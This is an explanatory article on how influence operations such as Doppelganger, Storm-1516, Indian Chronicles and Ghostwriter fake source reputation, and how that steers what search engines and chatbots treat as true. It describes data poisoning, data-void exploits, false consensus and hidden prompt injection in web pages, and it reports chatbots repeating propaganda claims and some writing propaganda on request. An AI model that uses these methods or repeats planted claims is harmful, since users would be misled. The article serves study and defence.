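# How adversaries game source reputation to steer what AI systems treat as true

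## How AI systems come to rely on a source

Source reputation is the standing that a source has with readers, search engines or AI models before anyone checks a particular claim. A national newspaper has far more of it than a website registered last week. People rely on reputation because they cannot check most of what they read, and chatbots rely on it for much the same reason. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of writing, and much of what chatbots tell users comes from web pages that strangers wrote.

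An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to change what people or systems believe. Such operations have long imitated respected sources, for example by copying a newspaper's website or inventing a research institute. They originally targeted human readers, but the same material can now reach chatbots, which may repeat it to people who never visit the original page.

A page can get into a chatbot's answer by two routes. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns from billions of documents. In retrieval, the finished system searches for documents and reads them before it answers. A short article on a local newspaper's website, reporting that the town's water plant failed a safety inspection, can illustrate both routes.

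### The article in pretraining

Most developers don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its open language model, describes how the text was collected and filtered. An article can enter the collection if Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public web pages, has copied it. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and reduced each to plain text. Automatic filters, mostly for spam, form and language, then cut the total to 38.8 billion.

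Then the team removed duplicates. If eleven other sites had carried the water article word for word, the team would have kept only one copy. It did the same with near-copies that differed only in a header or footer. This left 9.7 billion documents. A classifier scored them for quality, and the team used the scores to help decide how many times to include each document in the training mix, from zero for the worst to as many as seven for the best.

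During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and adjusts its internal numbers when it is wrong. The article is not kept as a document, but it slightly shifts what the model is likely to write about the town. That shift merges with the effects of all the other training text, so the model often cannot trace a statement back to its source page. This route is also slow. For example, Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of 2024, about a year before the report came out.

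One article among billions would normally have very little effect, but that doesn't guarantee safety. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) showed that about 250 planted documents could compromise models of every size tested, though those documents installed hidden triggers rather than teaching a false fact.

### The article in retrieval

Retrieval is faster and easier to trace. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it in 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Suppose one of these users asks whether the town's water is safe to drink.

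The model decides whether to search. When the researchers gave several models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825, so the article's chances of being found depend heavily on which product the user has open. If the model searches, it rewrites the question as one or more short queries. ChatGPT averaged about three per prompt. Later queries pick up words from earlier results, so a page can influence later searches.

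A search engine then returns a list of pages, averaging 43 per prompt for ChatGPT and 14 for DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok, but neither site appeared in Claude's results.

The model writes an answer from this list. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the addresses its searches returned, and on all four platforms the cited pages came from higher-ranked domains than the returned pages as a whole. The ranking Amani and colleagues used measures popularity, so their finding is that well-known sites have an advantage, although they describe the cited domains as more authoritative.

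AI systems also draw on pages they don't cite. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. The water article could supply the main point of the reply without being cited, so the user would not know to judge it as a source.

The advantage of popular sites has limits. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that 37% of the domains in AI search engines' results were missing from those of traditional engines, and that the AI engines favoured less popular domains. This is compatible with the result above, because a chatbot may pick the better-known pages from a list that includes less familiar sites. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a June 2025 post in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said its early research agents consistently chose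 content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search) over authoritative sources that ranked lower. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

### Signals that stand in for truth

Neither route includes a step that checks the article against the water plant itself. A model can check a calculation, run a program, or notice when a page contradicts something well established. But it can't directly check whether an inspector failed a particular plant last Tuesday, because it only has access to what people have written about the inspection. Search engines faced this difficulty first. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes them as statistical systems with a limited ability to understand the meaning of words, which use many indirect signals to estimate what page a searcher probably wants.

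A source-trust heuristic is a rule or learned habit by which a system treats a claim as more likely to be true because of who makes it, who cites it or how many sources repeat it. Language models have acquired such heuristics partly through training and partly through the search engines they use. The heuristics are reasonable because a source's reputation can be evidence of its accuracy. A newspaper that keeps printing falsehoods, for example, risks losing readers and being sued, so its name helps indicate how reliable its articles are. But an adversary can often produce the signals that these heuristics rely on without the conduct that normally earns them.

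The most obvious signal is a known name or web address. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that language models favour claims with a government or newspaper label over claims from private individuals, although repetition can reverse the preference. An adversary can get the benefit of a name through impersonation, invention or capture. Impersonation means copying a real outlet's title and design, often at an address that differs from the real one by only a few characters. Invention means making up a newspaper or institute that sounds as if it ought to exist. Capture means gaining control of what a real publication or reference work prints. A captured outlet is probably the hardest of the three for software to detect, because its name and address are genuine and only its editorial judgement has changed.

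When many sites link to a page, or many scholars cite a paper, it gains some of their standing. People can fake this support by paying for links or by publishing papers mainly to cite other papers. They can also launder a claim by passing it through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it seems to come from a respectable source. This can happen even if each intermediary quotes the previous one accurately.

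Agreement among sources is a third signal, which adversaries can fake through repetition. The Olmo team cites earlier work that used the number of copies of a document as a weak sign of its quality, presumably because people tend to copy things they find useful. But an adversary with a dozen websites can also copy a document, and reword the copies slightly so that they no longer look like copies. The result is false consensus, in which several sources seem to agree independently but share one origin.

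### Three reports or one report three times

A calculation shows how much that shared origin matters. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability of being true, and a report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply in odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four.

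Three independent reports:

(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, so the probability is 64/(64 + 9) = 64/73, or about 88%.

One report and two copies of it:

(1/9) × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9, so the probability is 4/(4 + 9) = 4/13, or about 31%.

The copies have a factor of one because, once the first report exists, they would appear whether the claim was true or false. A system that mistakes them for independent reports will treat a probably false claim as probably true. Counting ten copies as ten independent reports would raise its estimate above 99.99%, when the correct probability would still be 31%.

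Even 31% is too high for a planted story. The factor of four assumes that the first reporter had some contact with the facts. If an influence operation would have published the claim whether or not it was true, the original report also has a factor of one, and the probability stays at 10%.

Language models do not carry out this calculation when they write an answer, but it sets a standard for how much a set of reports ought to change anyone's mind. The standard is hard to apply because independence depends on where the information came from, and a list of search results mostly shows who published it. Three newspapers with separate owners may all have rewritten one press release. Two reporters who each telephoned the same official fall somewhere between the two cases above. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes source diversity from genuine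 independence of evidence. The false consensus built for its tests used what looked like an institution, a news site and a forum, all supporting one claim and none mentioning the others.

### Data voids

Sometimes there is nothing to compare a claim with, because reliable sources have published little or nothing on the topic and a search finds mostly unreliable ones. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for such topics in 2018. One of the first examples was "Harrold-Oklaunion", a search term for a Texas community of roughly 500 people. The first page of results consisted mostly of automatically generated pages about weather and property, and Golebiewski and danah boyd judged that a newcomer could get onto it with little effort. A search engine has to put something first, so a page can rank highly simply because it is the only source on a topic.

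Voids can also open suddenly. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours, before search engines had much reliable reporting to show, people on Twitter and Reddit worked to tie the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing protest movement. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media. Search pages cut off the attribution, so a mainstream magazine appeared to state the claim as fact.

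In a later edition, Golebiewski and boyd sorted data voids into five kinds: breaking news, new terms that manipulators coin, outdated terms that people still search for after publishers have dropped them, related ideas that different political camps search for in different words, and disturbing queries that respectable sites seldom address. Coined terms give an adversary the most control. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalled that the people behind such terms surrounded them with material so that searchers would find a whole body of it, rather than a single website. Filling a void this way also creates a false consensus.

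Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested whether chatbots are vulnerable to data voids, as search engines are. They made up 56 harmless false stories, published one page about each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page showed up in 31% of the answers. Pages on a long-established domain appeared far more often than that, and pages on the most obscure domains never appeared. Writing techniques that are supposed to attract citations from chatbots made no detectable difference. The site's standing therefore mattered even when no other page competed with the planted one.

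The 31% needs careful reading because it counts any appearance, including a bare link, and the questions already contained the planted terms, as if somebody had told the user to look them up. However, 73% of the answers that used or cited the page gave no warning about it. Guerra and colleagues also point out that readers can see from a page of search results when only blogs and fringe forums cover a topic, which a fluent paragraph hides.

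Some gaps in reliable information may exist only for AI systems. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that, among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. On some subjects, a person might find good reporting where an AI crawler that obeys these files finds mainly unreliable reporting. It is unclear how much this has changed chatbots' answers, because compliance is voluntary and the researchers measured access, not answers.

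### False evidence and false orders

This problem is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which a web page contains orders for the model, such as a hidden line telling it to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. Prompt injection works when the model mistakes text it was only supposed to read for instructions. In principle, the remedy is a strict separation in which the model takes orders only from the user and the developer and treats everything on a web page as material to assess.

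A model can correctly treat a forged inspection report on a web page as evidence to assess, yet wrongly accept it. Chen and colleagues note that a model may reject a planted instruction but still use fabricated evidence in its answer. In one pair of tests, they hid text in a page's code, either as commands or as factual statements, and counted how often the model recommended the attacker's product. With Gemini-3-Flash, the commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases and the statements in 18.2%. Most of the other 12 models resisted both. Still, training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not by itself teach it which statements to doubt.

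## Cloned newspapers and invented institutions

In the summer of 2022, Facebook users in Germany began to see links to fake articles attributed to *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and other large German publications. Some warned that sanctions against Russia would leave Germans short of bread, butter and beer. Others described Ukraine as corrupt or full of Nazis. The campaign, which became known as Doppelganger, is probably the best-documented influence operation to have impersonated real newspapers.

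### How the copies worked

Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) exposed the campaign in *Doppelganger*, a report for EU DisinfoLab, a European group that investigates disinformation. Between May and September 2022, the operators bought more than 50 web addresses that imitated 17 news outlets. A newspaper that owns its name with one ending, such as .de for Germany, doesn't automatically own it with the other 1,500 or so on sale. The operators bought *Der Spiegel*'s name with endings such as .ltd and .work. Sometimes they also changed a letter, such as replacing the i in *Bild* with an l. Of the 56 addresses the report lists, 46 imitated German outlets, including 13 that imitated *Der Spiegel*.

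The operators put an exact copy of the newspaper's page design at each address, with their own article in it. Most readers know a newspaper by its name and look, and few could recite its address. Software can compare addresses letter by letter, but language models may not.

The operators also controlled who saw the articles. Only the full link in a post or advertisement opened the fake page. Visitors who entered only the domain name were sent to the real newspaper's site. For articles in German, the system also checked the visitor's location, and people outside Germany were shown "Old Sultan", a tale by the Brothers Grimm. This helped to hide the operation from investigators. It would probably have hidden the articles from many AI crawlers too, since a crawler running in an American data centre would have received the tale instead of the article. The 2022 campaign was built for human readers,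 and any effect on chatbots would have been accidental.

To bring in those readers, the operators created Facebook pages in bulk, used them to promote a Doppelganger article and then abandoned them. They named one batch "Open opinion" in several languages and another with synonyms of "beautiful". They ran at least 12 ad campaigns, most of which never entered Meta's public archive of political advertising because Facebook hadn't classed them as political. One ad that did enter the archive cost between $200 and $299.

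The clones also supported one another. In July 2022 a copy of RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, polled readers on whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. The real agency warned its readers about the copy on 11 July. On 22 July a fake *Bild* page carried a video claiming that 68% of Ukrainian respondents wanted to live in Russia, and a fake *Spiegel* page ran a similar story. A German who compared the two would have seen what appeared to be two national publications agreeing and citing a Ukrainian source, but one operator controlled all three sites. The results of polls on the fake *Bild* site were already in the page's code before anybody voted, and they added up to only 95%.

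### Who ran it and who saw it

The first published leads came from T-Online, a German news site that the operators had imitated at eight addresses. An imitated outlet can spot fakes more easily because it knows what it has published. EU DisinfoLab then worked with Qurium, a Swedish foundation that does technical investigations. Data left in the fake videos showed that their makers used computers set to Russian, one of them also set to a Siberian time zone. The name of one project file combined "Germany" with a common abbreviation for Moscow. Alaphilippe and colleagues thought this evidence pointed to Russia, but they declined to name a culprit and could not rule out that someone was framing the Russians.

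In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains used in Doppelganger, a campaign it said the Russian government directed. Its court papers named the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, as one of the contractors. The legal grounds were money laundering and criminal misuse of trademarks, so the case rested on how the operators had paid for the sites and whose names they had used, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the articles were false.

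The seizures also revealed evidence of intent, which outsiders can rarely get from server records. JURIST's *US Justice Department announces measures targeting Russian disinformation* (2024) reports that Attorney General Merrick Garland cited an internal Kremlin planning document that set a goal for the campaign of securing Russia's preferred outcome in the coming US election. By then the operators were also using influencers and AI-generated content to drive traffic to the sites.

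The campaign's influence is harder to measure. In 2022 Alaphilippe and colleagues judged it a sophisticated failure. Most of its likes were fakes that the operators had paid for, and real users mocked the pages. One commenter congratulated the author on "a bonus of 800 rubles". Euronews (2024) cites a much larger later count by the non-profit AI Forensics, which found 3,826 pages of pro-Russian propaganda that reached 38 million users between August 2023 and March 2024. Reach usually means only that a post or advertisement appeared on somebody's screen, so the campaign quite possibly reached millions of people and persuaded hardly any of them.

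The Doppelganger campaign continued after it was exposed. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) describes hundreds of accounts on X that began sharing a fake *Spiegel* article about frozen pensions one afternoon in June 2024, almost two years after EU DisinfoLab published its findings. Researchers for Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* reported 1,236 posts to X that July, of which 623 were still online. Nearly six weeks later, X had suspended one of the 623 accounts. CeMAS, a German research centre, found the campaign still running in November 2024, after the American seizures. That isn't surprising, since a replacement address costs a few euros and the accounts that promote it are disposable.

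The Social Design Agency has since reportedly created thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia to manipulate search engines and chatbots, in an effort called "Project 2026". This account comes from OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* discusses leaked documents about the project. Such documents are good evidence of what a contractor wanted to do, but weaker evidence that it worked, because contractors want to impress their clients.

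### An earlier Iranian version

Doppelganger's methods had been used before. *Burned After Reading* (2019), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes Endless Mayfly, a network that published at least 135 fake articles and used 72 lookalike web addresses, most of them imitating news outlets. Citizen Lab attributed the network with moderate confidence to Iran or an actor aligned with it. Like Doppelganger, Endless Mayfly copied newspapers' names and designs, but it relied less on advertising and more on invented people who promoted the articles to journalists. Once an article had spread, the operators deleted it and redirected the link to the real newspaper, while screenshots stayed in circulation. After a fake *Haaretz* article about the Azerbaijani president's family disappeared in this way, an Armenian news agency alleged that *Haaretz* had deliberately withdrawn a scandalous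 story.

Its greatest success came in June 2017, when a fake page of *The Local*, a Swiss news site, reported that six Arab countries had asked FIFA to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. Reuters ran the story, and *Haaretz*, *The Jerusalem Post* and others followed before Reuters retracted it. A post under the name of one of the invented people also repeated the claim on a BuzzFeed page open to outside contributors. It cited the fake article and added that Reuters had reported the story too, although Reuters had relied on the same fake article. Reaching Reuters probably mattered more than all the clicks Citizen Lab could track. The 44 shortened links it followed brought only 21,686 clicks in total, and three of them accounted for 76.5% of those clicks.

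The network's weak point was its language. Citizen Lab's investigation began in April 2017 with an article that Reddit users had called dubious. Later, a supposed Arab analyst sent an article to another target, a Saudi dissident in Washington, who noticed its bad grammar and wrong address. The analyst had also typed a Persian letter in their Arabic chat. A language model would now remove most such errors.

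### Newspapers that never existed

Every cloned newspaper has an original, whose staff can complain and whose trademark prosecutors can enforce. An invented newspaper avoids both problems. It gives up the reputation of a particular title but keeps some of people's general trust in local papers, and few people outside Arizona would know whether the *Flagstaff Post* exists.

The *Boston Times* website belonged to a network of fake American local papers tied to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who moved to Moscow in 2016. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had counted 167 sites in the network by mid-2024. They carried false stories from a Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. Language models rewrote real news to fill the rest of the pages, so that each site would look like the work of a real newsroom.

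This was cheap, but it did cost money. In October 2024, *The Washington Post* reported, based on documents obtained by a European intelligence service, that a Russian military intelligence officer had paid Dougan, partly for a server on which he could generate text himself after Western AI services became difficult for him to use.

The best-known of these stories claimed that two associates of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million on his behalf. It appeared in late November 2023 in a video on a YouTube channel with hardly any followers. The next day DC Weekly, a site tied to Dougan, published the claim as news, with photographs and what it presented as sale documents. The article spread on social media while Congress was debating further aid to Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, shared the story. J. D. Vance, then a senator,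 said on a podcast that some people would cut Social Security so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht.

BBC reporters found in December that both yachts were still for sale. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina linked DC Weekly to Dougan through the server that hosted it. He denied any connection. In under a month the claim had spread to a newspaper, a congresswoman and a senator, but none of them had added any evidence to the video and its documents.

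The story's fame also led to fact-checks, which a chatbot searching for it today can find. A planted story that nobody notices gets no fact-checks, so a chatbot's search may turn up less that contradicts it than a search for one that fooled a senator.

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on Storm-1516's stories in mid-2024. It put each of 19 false claims to every chatbot three times, as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted propaganda. Of the 570 answers, 152 repeated the claim outright and 29 repeated it with a caution. Lawfare reports the combined share, 31.75%. The chatbots also failed to recognise sites such as the *Boston Times* as propaganda.

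The 31.75% figure combines two faults. One is following a harmful request to write a propaganda article, which a chatbot can do without treating the article's claims as true. The other is citing the *Flagstaff Post* in answer to a neutral question, where the chatbot has mistaken a fake newspaper for a reliable source. Because the figure includes both, it is too high as an estimate of how often an ordinary user would have encountered the second.

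The products NewsGuard tested in 2024 are long out of date. In August 2026 it ran an experiment with the American broadcaster NPR on false stories spread by foreign states. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), popular chatbots mostly pushed back. The AI summaries at the top of search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not. The 2024 test covered a single Russian operation, so comparing the two results doesn't give a rate of improvement.

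Dougan himself came to see chatbots as an audience. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) covers NewsGuard's research on the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish Russian propaganda. The article describes a talk in which an American fugitive in Moscow, apparently Dougan, foreshadowed the targeting of AI systems.

### A human-rights group under sanctions

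Adversaries also invent institutions other than newspapers. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. It presents itself as a charity that exposes discrimination, censorship and persecution, and it publishes what it calls investigations. In doing so, it trades on the reputation of groups that spend months interviewing witnesses. The United States and the European Union have both sanctioned it, so anyone who looks up the name can learn what it is.

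In *GEO for Geopolitics*, which the British think tank Demos published in July 2026, Miller, Perry and Devine tested whether AI models would notice. They took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, German and French. The claims were extreme, including one that Ukraine processes the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They put the questions to one model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers, or about four for each combination of claim, language and model.

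Of these answers, 16.6% served the foundation's purpose by endorsing a claim or treating its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% rejected or debunked the claims. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini offered one of its articles as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. Mistral Small 3.2 used another to support a story that Zelensky was mining cryptocurrency while his country ran short of electricity.

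The 16.6% is the better measure of the foundation's success, and it is still high for claims this lurid. Adding the 30.9% to it, for a total of nearly half, would overstate how many answers spread propaganda, because the answers in that share left out a fact that the user needed but didn't necessarily repeat a falsehood.

Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, attributes the result partly to the number of links. The answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, spread over sites that reinforce one another, so a single source looked like many. Miller and colleagues call this form of false consensus synthetic laundering. They also found that 98% of the pages they audited on the foundation's sites let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The pages seemed intended to let machines in, whereas Doppelganger's operators had turned most visitors away in 2022.

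That last finding can't show that the foundation was aiming at AI systems. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that a popular plugin for WordPress, the software behind a large share of websites, applies the setting by default. The same setting appears on Demos's own page about the study and on the Euronews article that reported it. Miller also thinks that the dense figures, confident tone and invented chains of attribution in the foundation's articles make models mistake them for authoritative ones. That may be so, but Guerra and colleagues found no detectable effect when they tested writing techniques meant to attract chatbots.

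The blog post also objects that the researchers asked leading questions, which make agreement more likely, and that few people would ask a chatbot about corpses in meat products unless they had already come across the story. It adds that the test did not distinguish information retrieved by search from information learned in training. The distinction matters for the remedy because a company can quickly block a site from its search results but cannot easily remove the site's content from a trained model. This objection is weaker for answers that linked to the foundation's pages, since a working link usually means that the model had searched.

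The companies mostly objected to which product the study had tested. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model, which had been available only to developers and never in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the study, for which users choose their own settings, from its finished product, Vibe Work, which has built-in reasoning and checks. OpenAI told *The Observer* more generally, as summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content.

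These points are fair about what most people see. Miller calls the five systems frontier models, but GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash are small, cheap ones. Developers do build cheap models into their own products, though, so someone using a shop's or a newspaper's chatbot may well be talking to one. The study is better evidence about those products than about the companies' best systems.

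A person familiar with Anthropic gave a different defence, saying that its model aims to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That is sensible in most political disputes. But Miller's complaint is that models treated the foundation's inventions as one side of a debate, which is already a substantial gain for an adversary.

Russia is not alone in inventing institutions. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes how marketers working for Israel's government set up a sham US research body, which they called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. Its website put out over 100 unsigned reports within about eight days, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A real institute would need years to produce that many, so publishing this quickly can be a sign that an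 institute is fake.

### False bylines on real sites

An adversary can also invent only the author and publish on an existing website. Citizen Lab counted 160 articles under the names of Endless Mayfly's invented people on 20 websites, most of which were unconnected with the network. A reader who checks the web address will find nothing wrong, and the operators don't have to buy a domain or build a readership.

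An AI company can sometimes see parts of an operation that outsiders can't, because the operators use its product for some of their work. In one Russian case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* traces the profile picture of a Telegram account called American Observer to a ChatGPT user, and notes unidiomatic English in the account's description. Outside investigators would have seen the odd English but not the user's history. But this kind of detection works only while adversaries keep using the company's product, and Dougan's server shows that some have already arranged to work without it.

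## Captured and revived institutions: Indian Chronicles, Ghostwriter and the Croatian Wikipedia

A careful reader may notice that an invented institute has no past, so some operations take over an institution that really existed. The Canners International Permanent Committee, for example, represented the canned-food industry until it closed in 2007. It later reappeared in Geneva, where it sent students to the United Nations to talk about Pakistan.

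The committee belonged to an operation that Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020) exposed for EU DisinfoLab and named Indian Chronicles. By their account, it began in 2005 and was still running 15 years later. Its main purpose was to discredit Pakistan and, to a lesser extent, China. They traced it to the Srivastava Group, a New Delhi business group, and counted more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries, more than 550 domain names, and at least ten UN-accredited organisations under the group's control.

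### Organisations brought back from the dead

UN accreditation lets a non-governmental organisation attend meetings and speak at the Human Rights Council. The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, an American body, was accredited but became inactive in the late 1970s. The operators revived it in 2005. Its former chairman, the international lawyer Louis B. Sohn, died in 2006, but he seemingly attended a Human Rights Council meeting in 2007 and an event in Washington in 2011.

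Anyone who looked up the commission would have found that its history and accreditation were real. The people who had earned them were gone, but nobody had cancelled the accreditation. The operators apparently cared little about an organisation's original purpose, since they also revived groups that had worked for peace or the environment. Once revived, the accredited bodies gave speaking slots to unaccredited think tanks that the Srivastava Group had set up.

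A revived organisation with no real members should not be taken at its word, but its claims may still be true. Machado and colleagues stressed that their report was not a judgement on human rights in Pakistan and should not be used against genuine minority movements there.

### One claim from Brussels to Delhi

The network spread the claim that European leaders supported the Indian army's "surgical strikes" in Pakistan. The Caravan's *ANI, Srivastava Group named in massive EU disinformation campaign* gives this as an example of how the network manufactured declarations of solidarity with the Indian government, in this case before the 2019 election.

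Claims of this kind started with real politicians. The group's organisations lobbied members of the European Parliament to write opinion articles, drafted questions for them to ask and took some on trips to Kashmir. The articles appeared on EP Today, a website that looked like a magazine about the Parliament but belonged to the network. Asian News International (ANI), one of India's largest news agencies, quoted the site as credible European media. Indian newspapers and television channels then reproduced ANI's reports without checking them.

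According to The Tribune, Machado explained that a remark one member made in a personal capacity would end up sounding like the official position of the whole Parliament. More than 500 fake local news sites in 95 countries helped repeat such material. Most of it was meant for readers in India, who were unlikely to know how little attention the European outlets received in Europe.

An Indian reader who looked into the story would have found an elected politician, a signed article and an established news agency, all genuine. The deception was to present EP Today as an independent publication and one politician's opinion as a parliament's. All 500 copies repeated that opinion, which lobbyists had asked for.

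Machado and colleagues say that ANI amplified an operation that the Srivastava Group led. Amplifying the operation is a weaker charge than helping to run it, since a news agency can carry planted material through carelessness or because its customers like it. The investigators wrote only that the operation served Indian interests. According to The Caravan, the French publication *Les Jours* suggested that Indian intelligence services were involved.

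### The evidence and the replies

The inquiry began by accident when EU DisinfoLab, while looking into possible Russian disinformation, noticed that EP Today was republishing articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT, The Wire reports. From there, investigators relied mostly on domain registrations. According to Global Voices (2020), the network had bought more than 400 domain names through private or company email addresses belonging to one man, Ankit Srivastava. Many of the sites dated from a time when operators took less trouble to hide. Someone starting the same operation today could register every domain anonymously, which would leave investigators with much less evidence.

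Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament, used a right of reply to EU DisinfoLab's report, together with the South Asia Democratic Forum and a group called ARCHumankind. Casaca argued that parts of the report were unsubstantiated, suggested that EU DisinfoLab had a hidden agenda and denied having heard of a parliamentary group that it had linked to him. EU DisinfoLab reworded some sentences and updated a footnote but stood by its findings. It pointed out that Casaca had not disputed its evidence that the forum's web address was registered from an email account used for many of the network's other domains. The Quint asked ANI for a response but had received none when it published its story.

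The operation's effect on opinion is uncertain. Machado and colleagues list demonstrations, posters across Geneva, events inside the European Parliament and controversial trips by its members. Most of these are the operation's own activities. They show that the operators were busy and could get into important buildings, but not how many people changed their minds.

The network kept operating after it was exposed. After EU DisinfoLab's first report in 2019, which described 265 fake local news sites, two of the network's outlets closed and EU Chronicle replaced EP Today. In less than six months, 11 members of the European Parliament had written or endorsed articles for the new site. ANI copied its content 13 times in that period, according to National Herald. EU DisinfoLab's *#BadSources* (2023) examined non-existent sources that ANI had quoted. It describes a Canadian think tank, once chaired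 by a former member of Canada's parliament, that was dissolved in 2014 but whose website kept publishing. The website looked like any other think tank's, but a search of the Canadian company register would have shown that the organisation had been dissolved.

### Ghostwriter's break-ins

Hackers can exploit a news outlet's reputation by breaking into its website, without having to revive a defunct institution or persuade anyone. In September 2019 kaunas.kasvyksta.lt, a local news site in Lithuania's second-largest city, carried an article claiming that German soldiers had desecrated a Jewish cemetery there. The Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2020) reported that someone had broken into the site and planted the article.

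In July 2020, the American cybersecurity company Mandiant linked this incident to others and named the campaign Ghostwriter. The campaign had been running since at least March 2017 and mostly targeted people in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland with stories meant to turn them against NATO's presence in the region. Mandiant judged with moderate confidence that the incidents were part of the same campaign and served Russian security interests.

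In the boldest cases, the hackers got into a news site's content management system, the software that journalists use to write and publish articles. Schneier on Security's *Fake Stories in Real News Sites* (2020) quotes a *Wired* account of how the hackers posted their own stories, then drew attention to them with forged emails, social media posts and opinion pieces on sites that accept outside contributions. At least 14 invented people, posing as locals, journalists and analysts, helped spread the campaign's material, according to SecurityWeek.

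Checking the domain name would have exposed every one of Doppelganger's cloned newspapers, but not the cemetery story, which came from the newspaper's own domain and server. The padlock in a reader's browser would not have helped either, because it shows only that the connection to the server is secure. The site's age, design and inbound links were also genuine. Readers could not tell from any of these who was logged in when the article was published.

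A reliability rating for the whole site has the same limit. It summarises the newsroom's past conduct, and the newsroom didn't write this article. To catch a planted story, a reader or a program has to compare it with something outside the page, such as other reports of the event, a statement from the local police or a denial from the editors. There may be none of these in the first hours after the story appears.

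Mandiant's 2021 update added more than twenty incidents. In five operations between October 2020 and January 2021, the attackers took over Polish officials' social media accounts, which gave them another genuine source to post from. By then Mandiant had high confidence that a suspected state-sponsored espionage group it called UNC1151 carried out at least some of the campaign. But SecurityWeek quotes the company's warning that it could not attribute everything to the group because of gaps in the evidence, including evidence about the website break-ins. The attribution is therefore weakest for those break-ins, which Ghostwriter used to exploit newspapers' reputations.

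DFRLab's *Info attack targeting Lithuania bears hallmarks of Operation Ghostwriter* (2021) describes a later, similar case in which hackers posted appeals on several small Lithuanian websites for money to fund the inauguration of Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the Belarusian opposition leader. The bank details in matching posts from hacked social media accounts belonged to a Polish hospice in Lithuania. Similar methods are modest evidence of who was responsible, since anyone can read about Ghostwriter and copy it. Small websites are probably attractive targets because they have little money for security, and local readers may trust them as much as a national newspaper.

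### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

The people who took over the Croatian Wikipedia stayed for about a decade because they were its administrators and had authorized access. A newspaper, by contrast, can usually shut hackers out once it notices them.

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. Volunteers write each one, set its rules and choose its administrators, who can delete pages, protect them from changes and block other editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, rarely intervenes. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian speakers can read one another's languages without much trouble, but each language has had its own edition since 2003, alongside an older one in Serbo-Croatian.

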